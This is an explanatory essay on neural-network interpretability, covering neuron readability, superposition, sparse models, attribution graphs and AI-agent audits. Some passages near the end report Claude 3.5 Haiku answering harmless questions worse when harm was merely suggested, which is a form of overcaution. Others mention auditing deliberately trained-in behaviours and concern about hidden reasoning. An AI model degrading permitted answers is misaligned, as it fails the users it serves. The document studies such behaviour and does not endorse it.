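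The comparison is even more lopsided than it looks, because each neuron has input weights in one matrix and output weights in another. Splitting the MLP layers by neuron would therefore produce two rank-one pieces per neuron, or 24,576 in total.

Part of the gap comes from the model's dimensions. The residual stream has 768, so the matrix that connects it to the neurons can be written as a sum of 768 rank-one pieces, whatever the layer computes. The count is informative only because VPD's pieces also have to be rarely needed and separately removable. VPD allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns so that it can represent functions in superposition, but it didn't use the extra pieces.

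VPD found 9,972 mechanisms, but the network may have more. Superposition should mostly involve rare features, and a decomposition that loses as much as this one did is likely to miss those first. The count also leaves out subcomponents whose average importance is below one in a million.

It is also unclear whether VPD would recognize computation in superposition if it were there. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2025) found that the toy network Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues had built for such a test probably contained none. The 50-neuron network by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim would be a better test, because it does seem to compute 100 functions. If VPD found about 100 subcomponents in that network's input weights, Linsefors's argument would be much stronger. If it found 50 or fewer, the low count in the language model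 would be weak evidence for that argument.

Even if the count is right, it isn't evidence that neurons are the right units. With about 460 subcomponents for 3,072 neurons, either most neurons in that layer do very little, or many subcomponents write to groups of neurons. In the second case, the MLP layer would be free of superposition, as Linsefors expects, but its units would be patterns across neurons, which is closer to the distributed view than to Cammarata's. Goodfire has released the code, so others can check how many neurons each subcomponent involves.

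## Do architecture and training make neurons unreadable?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition to look for parts of a trained network that are easier to understand than its neurons. They can also change how they build and train the network. If ordinary changes like these make neurons readable, then opacity comes from particular designs, and developers have some choice about how hard their models are to understand.

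### InceptionV1 with newer parts

Early researchers thought deep layers were a jumble, in large part because of the last layer of InceptionV1. According to 雷峰网, they thought people could understand only about 5% of its neurons. Cammarata has since retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, but with newer architectural features, and now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

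He describes the changes as ordinary improvements meant to help deep layers learn. 雷峰网 gives ConvNeXt, a 2022 image network, as an example of the newer designs. ConvNeXt has residual connections, which give it a residual stream like a transformer's. InceptionV1 has none, so each layer must pass on everything later layers will need, along with its own results. That may be what Cammarata means when he writes that architectural problems made the later layers overflow.

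Residual connections can't be enough to make the neurons of language models readable, though. GPT-2 XL has them, and OpenAI's 2023 project found only 1.7% of the model's neurons interpretable.

Cammarata's tools also improved over the years, which must account for some of the rise from 5%. But when he retrains the original design, its deep layers are still messy, which suggests that the architecture makes a real difference.

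The last layer of an image classifier may also be an easy case. In InceptionV1 it has 1,024 neurons, and the network sorts images into 1,000 classes, so training could give almost every class its own neuron. Language models have no such match between neurons and answers. Cammarata trained other versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible, which helps test whether legibility depends on this match. If "size" means the number of weights and only the width changed, the number of neurons per layer varied about 17-fold, because weights grow with the square of the width. Versions much smaller than the original would then have had far fewer neurons than classes.

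These judgements are Cammarata's own. He has put the readable network online, where anyone can browse its neurons. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues adds little on this point because it is about the gated neurons of language models. Judgements from outside raters would be stronger evidence, if they compared neurons from the old and new designs without knowing which design each neuron came from.

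### Ten neurons instead of 480

雷峰网 describes a harsher test on the original InceptionV1, in which Cammarata cut an early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose this layer because information cannot bypass it through a residual stream. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, this one should have done so.

All ten neurons were readable, but each responded to a wider range of patterns. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a larger set. If the ten neurons had held the old detectors in superposition, a sparse autoencoder should have recovered them. Instead, the autoencoder's features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

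This is good evidence that the layer did not pack its features, but the superposition view may predict the same result. In the toy models, sharing dimensions helps only when features are rare, and curves and circles appear in most photographs. The evidence is also stronger if the squeezed network still classifies images well, because a network that has discarded most of the information has little left to pack.

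The smaller versions of the retrained network are therefore better evidence against superposition. Their last layers had to handle rare, particular kinds of car and dog, but according to Cammarata those layers still grouped related things together.

### Rewarding a network for using single neurons

Cammarata's changes made neurons readable as a side effect. Anthropic researchers had tried to do it deliberately in 2022, by giving transformers a different activation function called SoLU (softmax linear unit):

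SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of sums for all the neurons in a layer. Softmax turns the list into shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest entries.

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature produces the sums (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU outputs about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is spread as (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, each neuron outputs only 0.5. The feature keeps 95% of its strength on one neuron but only 25% when spread over four, which creates an incentive during training to align features with neurons.

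The researchers compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and 50 billion weights. For each neuron, a rater read about 20 passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which kind of model it came from. Raters quickly formed a clear hypothesis about what activated the neuron for 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones. Even 35% is far higher than what the 2023 projects found in other models, probably because raters needed only a plausible first impression.

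On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after the activation function recovered nearly all of the lost performance, but the researchers came to suspect that it did so partly by allowing some superposition to return. Normalization rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Weak activations stay negligible when one neuron fires strongly, but when none does, normalization makes them larger, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can still reach later layers. If they are right, some features would become easier to read and others harder.

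The researchers took this as moderate evidence for superposition. However, SoLU weakens any pattern in which many neurons are active together, whether or not each neuron has one clear job. If a model recalls a fact through 20 readable neurons that each add a little to the answer, SoLU interferes with that too. The loss in performance shows that models benefit from using many neurons at once, which people on all sides of the debate can accept.

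SoLU is more useful as a warning about methods. Raters who saw only strong activations would have missed the features the researchers worried about. Cammarata's figure of 99 to 100% could have the same weakness. Researchers could set the weak activations in his retrained network to zero and measure how much accuracy falls, which would show how much of the network's accuracy depends on the readable activations.

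### Transformers made mostly of zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons instead (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many different computations.

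They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same loss on the training data.

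The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the other neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts next.

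Gao and colleagues understood the parts of a circuit that closes nested lists well enough to predict its mistakes. The model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose it closes two lists at once when the average is above 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, so it closes both lists. The same two brackets in forty tokens give 0.05, so it should wrongly close only one. They found that the model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also make the model close two lists instead of one by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

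These are unusually complete explanations, but the researchers picked three of the simplest-looking circuits to study by hand, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread across several neurons that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In its sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The comparison includes a sparse and a dense model trained on the same collection of simple stories, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap.

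If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. But Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. They don't expect such models ever to match the best commercial ones.

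Part of that factor arises because current chips are built for dense matrices, and part because the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, so it does not measure the value of superposition. Some mixing remains, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of neurons might be useful in itself, or that much wider models might get rid of it.

The router in a mixture of experts is a restriction that takes less compute. Gao and colleagues expect it to let a model have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition, and they cite work by Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson on superposition in such models. Herbst and colleagues found expert neurons less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, but Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar. If about 90% of poles in a dense model already count as having one main job by Cammarata's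 measure, experts have little room to score higher. Herbst and colleagues' probes may detect finer differences.

### Does overlap explain why larger models are better?

If superposition makes models better, developers have a reason to keep it even if it is inconvenient for researchers. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is an important reason loss falls predictably as models grow.

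They used a toy network much like the one that produces the pentagon, but gave its features different frequencies. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks every weight a little at each step. With strong decay, the network represented only the most common features. When they reversed the setting so that the feature directions grew towards length 1, the network represented all the features, but their directions overlapped.

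Without superposition, the loss comes from features the network leaves out, so the benefit of extra width depends on how common those features are. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^1.2, doubling the width *m* reduces the loss by about 13%. With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between features. The average squared overlap between their directions is about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

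For real models, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

*L* = *C*/*m*^α + *L*₀

where *L*₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. Across four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion weights, they found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

The agreement is striking, but it could have other causes. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the toy network has no layers that process anything, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. They also found average squared overlaps of about 1/*m* in the real models, but random directions have the same average, so this measurement is weak evidence about what training did.

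The measured overlaps are between the vectors that models use to score each vocabulary token. Like the "utions" weight in the one-layer model, they are evidence of superposition in the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects it. The study doesn't examine MLP neurons, which could be readable even if much of a model's performance depends on superposition in the residual stream.

Liu and colleagues recommend that developers encourage superposition to get better performance from smaller models. Those who do should check how it affects the neurons, because the effect could differ between the residual stream and the MLP layers.

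### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise a different worry, that training may build the same concept several times. They compared two networks that each draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a small image for each neuron, which shows everything that neuron ever does.

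One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to produce new pictures. The other network had an equivalent architecture but started with random weights. The researchers trained it to copy the finished skull picture using gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

The evolved and trained networks produce pictures of a skull that look identical, but their neurons look different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network builds the two halves of the skull separately, out of irregular patches, and its neurons show no symmetry until the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing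 one in the trained network distorts the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it has several separate mechanisms where one would do, and "entangled", because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. They checked whether other axes would reveal a tidier structure, but found none by looking at the principal components of the activations or by changing the weights in random directions.

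Fracture creates a different problem from superposition. It spreads one concept over several mechanisms that each work in only some cases, so a researcher might describe one mechanism correctly but wrongly conclude that the network always uses it for that concept. Kumar and colleagues see the rules of thumb that language models use for arithmetic as an example of fracture.

One skull is limited evidence about language models, however. The trained network learned from a single picture, so representing symmetry as a general rule would have helped it little. The researchers suggest that training on many skulls might unify the two halves, but they haven't tested this. The comparison also favours Picbreeder, because its users kept choosing pictures that had interesting offspring, which selects for networks whose weights control meaningful things.

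The experiment also doesn't show that gradient descent is to blame. In an earlier study, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed target picture. Kumar and colleagues, who cite that study, suspect that aiming directly at one goal matters more than the algorithm. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is consistent with this, since it also came from ordinary training towards a fixed goal, though on about a million images rather than one.

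Behaviour can't easily show whether large models are fractured. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got it right for every kind of object. It might have learned one general way to count, or enough separate ways to cover every case anyone tried.

### Cleaner, or only finer-grained?

In the largest experiment with human judges, units were no easier to interpret in larger networks or newer designs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine image networks with more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights. For each unit, participants saw images that activated it strongly and images that activated it least, then picked which of two new images would activate it more.

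Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and their scores hardly varied between networks. No network was easier to read than InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the study). Participants scored lower on the newest designs tested, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers.

This seems to contradict Cammarata directly, but the two comparisons were of different things. Zimmermann and colleagues took units from InceptionV1 only at the ends of its blocks, but their ConvNeXt units also came from normalization layers and the outputs of residual connections, where the architecture gives no reason for single units to be readable. This doesn't explain the results for the vision transformers, whose units all came from MLP layers.

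A unit that responds to two kinds of object could also pass the test easily. If the example images for the cat-and-car neuron include both cats and cars, a person can match a new picture of a cat to them. Scores also fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose new images that activated the unit slightly less strongly, at the 99th percentile instead of the maximum.

More training data changed where the readable units were. In the two networks trained on 400 million images instead of about a million, later layers were easier to read than earlier ones. Average readability didn't improve, and the researchers suggest that the later layers may have become more readable at the expense of the earlier ones.

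inneratom-ai measured how many neurons language models of different sizes need on each token, but not how readable those neurons are. The claim that scale makes neurons finer-grained therefore rests mainly on Cammarata's own reading of his image networks. That claim is compatible with the flat scores Zimmermann and colleagues found, because a neuron for all cars and a neuron for one model of car can be equally easy to recognize.

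Running Tigges and colleagues' tests on every size of Gemma 3 could show whether neurons become cleaner, dirtier or only finer-grained as models grow. The number of modes per neuron should fall with model size if neurons become cleaner and rise if they become dirtier. If they only become finer-grained, the number of modes should stay about the same while each neuron fires on a smaller share of the text.

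## Would understanding every part explain the whole?

Suppose the simple-parts view is right, and a person can describe what almost every neuron in a large model does. Qwen3-32B, which Cammarata's group audited, has 3.3 million poles. Describing each in 20 words would take about 65 million words. Researchers could search these descriptions, but they would still have only a list of parts.

It would also have gaps, because Cammarata and his colleagues can't yet explain 2 to 4% of the poles. If these are spread evenly through the model, a computation that uses 200 neurons will include four to eight of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is below 2%.

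Connections are a bigger problem, because a neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream. That gives about 1.3 trillion pairs among the model's 1.6 million neurons. Two dot products describe the direct link in each pair, one of the earlier neuron's output vector with the later neuron's gate vector and one with its up vector. All 2.6 trillion dot products can be computed from the 25 billion weights in the MLP layers, so a full table of connections would be about a hundred times as long as a list of those weights.

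Most pairs of neurons probably matter little, but a sizable minority may matter. A thousand neurons form at most about 500,000 pairs, so the 100,000 connections that Arora and colleagues needed for their verb circuit were at least a fifth of those possible. inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token, so the number of relevant pairs could grow even faster than the number of neurons.

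A description of every neuron would still leave out the attention weights. Qwen3-32B has 64 attention heads in each layer, or 4,096 altogether. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head computes about 500,000 attention weights, one for each token paired with itself or an earlier token. Across all heads, that makes about two billion weights.

### A chip with no mysterious parts

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari console, and simulated its 3,510 transistors. A transistor in this chip is a switch that lets current through when the voltage on its control wire is high. Jonas and Kording had access to every connection and every signal.

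They ran three games on the simulated chip and removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. A transistor does something far more general than run a particular game, such as passing on one bit during an addition, but one game may need that operation when the others don't. A careless researcher might therefore have concluded that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

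A useful explanation of the chip starts at a higher level than single transistors. Two transistors in a row can form a gate that outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Four of these gates, made from eight transistors, can compute the last digit of the sum of two binary digits, and larger arrangements can add whole numbers. You could describe each transistor perfectly without mentioning addition.

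Engineers know these levels because they designed the chip around them. Nobody designed levels into a language model, and it may not have any as tidy. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what a computation in a neural network is, including how to tell where one circuit ends and another begins.

You can usually learn something about the text from the Colorado neuron's activity, whereas you can't learn anything about what is on the screen from a conducting transistor. A catalogue of neurons would therefore be more informative than a catalogue of transistors, but it would still leave out how the model combines them.

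The roundworm *C. elegans*, often mentioned in the same debate, has only 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of their wiring in 1986. For decades afterwards, biologists couldn't work out from the map how the worm would behave. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the mapped connections.

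The worm is weaker evidence than the chip that understanding every part of a neural network may not explain the whole. Biologists knew the worm's wiring but not the strength of each connection or the chemical signals, whereas researchers can read every weight and activation in an open model.

### Neurons that add up to an integral

Small networks trained on modular addition are a closer match to language models. In one common type of solution, each neuron is easy to describe. If you place the possible sums around a clock face, the neuron's activation rises and falls like a wave as the sum moves around it, and ReLU cuts off the part below zero. The neurons differ in where their waves peak.

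These descriptions don't explain why the network gets the right answer. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues worked that out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). They found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve, each contributing one rectangle. Leaving out a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers, the score for a candidate answer is

Σᵢ ReLU(cos(θ + φᵢ)) × cos(γ + 2φᵢ) × Δ

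Here 2θ is the angle of the correct sum, γ is the angle of the candidate answer, φᵢ sets where neuron *i*'s wave peaks, and Δ is the spacing between neighbouring values of φᵢ. As the number of neurons grows, the total approaches an integral whose value is

⅔ cos(2θ − γ)

This is largest when the candidate is the correct answer. For θ = 0 and the correct answer, 8 evenly spaced neurons give a score of 0.79 and 16 give 0.69. The exact value is 0.67.

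No single neuron's description includes the integral, but Yip and colleagues found it by studying those neurons and their weights, so the readable parts were a good place to start. Their network also did only one thing, and its task had an exact right answer, which made it much easier to recognize what the parts were doing together.

### Can an explanation be much shorter than the network?

Some researchers doubt that such a summary exists for large models. In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. The trained network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about those objects. The code and the training data are enough to build the network, but they explain very little about how it recognizes a dog.

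A complete description of a language model would have to be long simply because it would include every fact the model stores. In controlled experiments, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) found that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 32 billion weights could hold 64 billion bits. English text is estimated to carry roughly one bit of information per character, so this is equivalent to the content of about 100,000 books.

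You can explain how a telephone directory works without reading out the numbers. Similarly, if a model's knowledge is mostly a large table and a few general procedures for using it, an explanation could describe the procedures without listing the facts in the table. This is more plausible if the model's parts are simple, because researchers could then look up the entries by reading neurons.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think even the procedures may be too complicated to understand. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to other complex systems whose overall behaviour is hard to derive from their parts. They doubt that anyone can reduce the workings of such a large model to an explanation a person could grasp. The history of AI partly supports them. Programmers spent decades writing rules for translation and object recognition, but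 networks with far more adjustable numbers did better. If a short set of rules could predict everything a language model does, people could run those rules instead of the model.

This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation that predicts what a model will do on any input, but it is weaker against explanations of particular answers. Meteorologists can often explain why it rained yesterday, even though they can't predict the weather on a given day next year.

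### What "less than 0.01%" could mean

Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting on Cammarata's essay. Hilton thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

A model's workings have no agreed unit of measurement, so the percentage could mean very different things. If you count poles, 0.01% of Qwen3-32B is about 330. People could read descriptions of that many in an afternoon, so the figure would be much too low.

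Hilton's figure is more plausible as a measure of how well explanations could replace the model. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and researchers replace it with a program that contains only what they can explain. On Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla fit, a model trained with 0.01% of the original compute would have a loss of about 2.97, so it would typically give the right next token a probability of about 5%, compared with the original model's 13.5%. Hilton's figure would then mean that the researchers' program did worse than the model trained with less compute.

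Nobody has built such a program for one of the best models, but the work of Tigges and colleagues suggests a way to start. They simulated neurons one at a time, using a description of each. Replacing every neuron in a layer with its simulation at once, and then every neuron in several layers, would show how quickly the errors build up. If the loss rose only a little, a catalogue of neurons would explain much more than Hilton allows.

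Hilton (2026) applies a stricter standard of understanding in *AlgZoo*, which describes networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that he and his collaborators trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but failed to understand it fully. By comparison, a single neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 weights.

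A neuron with 15,360 weights isn't necessarily harder to understand than a whole network with 432. The neuron only computes two weighted sums and multiplies them after applying a fixed function, while the network can combine many steps into an algorithm. *AlgZoo* is good evidence that describing each step doesn't automatically explain the result. It is weaker evidence about how hard language models are to explain, because a very small network has so few weights that it may use each one for several purposes.

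Hilton thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. If so, the lack of larger successes may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to work on.

### Tracing one answer at a time

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to trace whole computations using the sparse features of a transcoder instead of neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an "attribution graph" that shows which active features contributed to which others and to the model's answer.

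In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The graph therefore showed that the model had chosen a possible rhyme in advance, which the output alone couldn't show.

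Jack Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph captured only part of the computation, and one for a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours to understand. A quarter is respectable for a new method, but each graph explained only a single answer. Supporting a general claim about how a model writes poetry would require many graphs, and someone would have to check that they all show the same mechanism.

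The graphs also treated attention as fixed. They could show what information a head moved between two tokens, but not why the head attended to that token. In later work in 2025, Harish Kamath and colleagues extended the method to this step. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions. If the features at the first position have strengths *f*ᵢ and directions *d*ᵢ, and those at the second have strengths *g*ⱼ and directions *e*ⱼ, the score is

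Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢ*g*ⱼ(*d*ᵢᵀ*Me*ⱼ)

where *M* is a fixed matrix for that head. Every term belongs to a pair of features. With 300 active features at each position, a single score has 90,000 terms, so the method is practical only if a few of them account for most of the total.

In at least one case, Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic traced a model's errors to an interaction between its features. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but only 62 when they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Features for refusal and features for detected harm together made certain attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Weakening a single refusal feature raised the number of correct answers to 120.

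This clearly explains a behaviour that matters for safety, and the result of the intervention supports the explanation. But the crucial step was in the attention layers, so someone who had only a perfect description of every neuron would have missed it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this used to be the team's main aim, and that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions are only weak evidence that complete explanations are impossible. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents of misbehaviour and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and both make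 partial answers more urgent.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers who use attribution graphs decide for themselves when an explanation is satisfying. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list, then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each one.

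Anyone can prove this without understanding the network by running it on every possible list. If each list has four numbers and each number can take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million lists to check. Someone who knows how the network works can avoid checking every list. For example, if an attention head attends most to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies whatever that head attends to, they can check those two facts instead.

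A proof that needs less computation but still guarantees high accuracy therefore shows more understanding. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more knowledge of the mechanism, and that more accurate descriptions of it led to better guarantees.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that had no evident structure. Suppose an explanation accounts for everything except 100 small errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out and usually add up to no more than about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every error is 0.01 and the total is 1. If the right answer leads the next best by only 0.5, the proof fails, even though the errors would almost never add up to enough to change the network's answer.

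A language model has far more such errors, including any interference in its residual stream. It also has no exact specification of correct behaviour that researchers could try to prove it meets. Hilton's organization has looked for a less strict alternative to proof, in which researchers can assume that small errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. That would allow useful estimates where a proof is infeasible, but the estimates could be badly wrong if the errors were related.

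### Handing the work to AI agents

Cammarata proposes dealing with the problem of scale by having large numbers of AI agents run experiments. This already looks feasible for individual neurons. If describing one pole cost a dollar, a catalogue of Qwen3-32B would cost about $3.3 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. At the same price, describing every pair of neurons would cost $1.3 trillion, so agents would have to choose which connections to investigate, for example by starting from a behaviour and tracing it back.

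Some evidence suggests that agents can find neurons that are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on their descriptions, the texts that activated them most and what they added to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. These audits compared each neuron with the same neuron before the extra training, so the auditor had to explain only what had changed, which is much easier than explaining the whole model.

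Running more experiments also creates more opportunities for false discoveries. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

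Agents could make this much worse. If they tested all 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in Qwen3-32B, and each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a connection that wasn't there, they would report about 1.3 billion false connections. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and specific alternatives to test it against. Researchers should also ask whether the evidence could ever favour one explanation over all the others. Agents could do these checks too, but only if someone asked them to.

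Even if the agents' explanations are right, it is unclear who understands the model. A person might read a one-page summary of thousands of experiments and have to take most of it on trust. Similarly, no engineer knows every detail of a modern airliner, but people can still find out why one failed by consulting specialists and checking their conclusions. The comparison fails if the specialists are AI models that nobody understands well, especially if they tend to make the same mistakes as the model they are studying.

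Researchers can test how much people learn from the agents' explanation by asking two groups to predict a model's behaviour on new prompts. One group would use the explanation, and the other would have only the prompts and some examples of earlier behaviour. If the explanation doesn't improve people's predictions, they haven't learned from it, though the agents may have learned something.

### Concepts that people don't have

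A network may also be hard to understand because some of what it has learned is unfamiliar to people. Even in a model small enough to study completely, a neuron could respond to exactly one property that nobody has a word for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns it finds are often difficult for people to understand.

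Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an extract from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins on this problem. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". He thinks this is avoidable because other tools, possibly also based on AI, could break the solutions into manageable pieces.

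Been Kim of Google DeepMind and her colleagues have tried to teach people such concepts. They looked for them in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself rather than studying human games. They selected concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, because these were likely to be teachable. They then gave grandmasters puzzles that illustrated the concepts but did not explain them in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the concepts, though it was hard to judge how completely.

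Chess is a favourable case because a puzzle has a move that the program ranks best, and grandmasters already know most of what they need to see why that move works. Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent. Scientists would also be unhappy with a method they could use but not explain to colleagues.

This is probably a smaller problem for language models, which learn mostly from human writing and therefore from concepts people already use. It could matter more as models learn more from solving problems by trial and error. It may also account for some of the poles that Cammarata's group can't yet explain, since the texts that activate a neuron would look unrelated to a reader whether the neuron has one unfamiliar function or several unrelated ones.

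Kim's check for teachable concepts suggests a way to tell them apart. Researchers could show a separate model some of the texts that activate an unexplained pole, leaving out one type of text. If the separate model could still predict the pole's activations on that type, the pole would probably have one coherent function that people haven't yet put into words. If it could predict activations only on the types it had seen, the pole would more likely be a mixture.

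## What each view implies for research

A group that wants to explain a language model must decide early which units to describe, because that choice determines what tools it builds and whether it must first train a second model. The three views lead to different choices, and researchers are pursuing each one. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved much of their effort to work that doesn't depend on which view is right.

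### If the parts are simple

On the simple-parts view, researchers should take the neurons as they are, describe each one, test the descriptions and record which neurons work together. This work began before Cammarata's essay. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to write the descriptions cheaply, and these scored about as well as a human expert's in automated evaluations.

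They also produced the description of the "John" neuron that doesn't mention John. That description covers when the neuron fires, so a better catalogue would add what each neuron contributes, for instance by using the J-lens. Tigges and colleagues have put a newer neuron atlas online with their study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Neurons have a practical advantage for a shared project like this. Two laboratories that study neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the same model are studying the same object, so each can correct the other's description. Sparse autoencoders learn largely different features from one training run to the next, so descriptions of one autoencoder's features are of limited use to researchers working with another. Neurons also keep the same layer and number when a developer trains a model further, so researchers can compare the same neuron before and after.

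### Testing neurons on safety tasks

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text, steering models and auditing them. Most tools for these jobs require a learned dictionary or labelled examples, but neurons don't. A neuron already outputs a number at each token, so it can serve as a detector once someone sets a threshold. One steers with it by adding a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream.

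The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors, they generally beat searches for keywords or similar text but usually not trained classifiers, so a classifier is usually still the better choice for a group with plenty of labelled examples. Neurons could help detect new kinds of misbehaviour for which nobody has collected examples.

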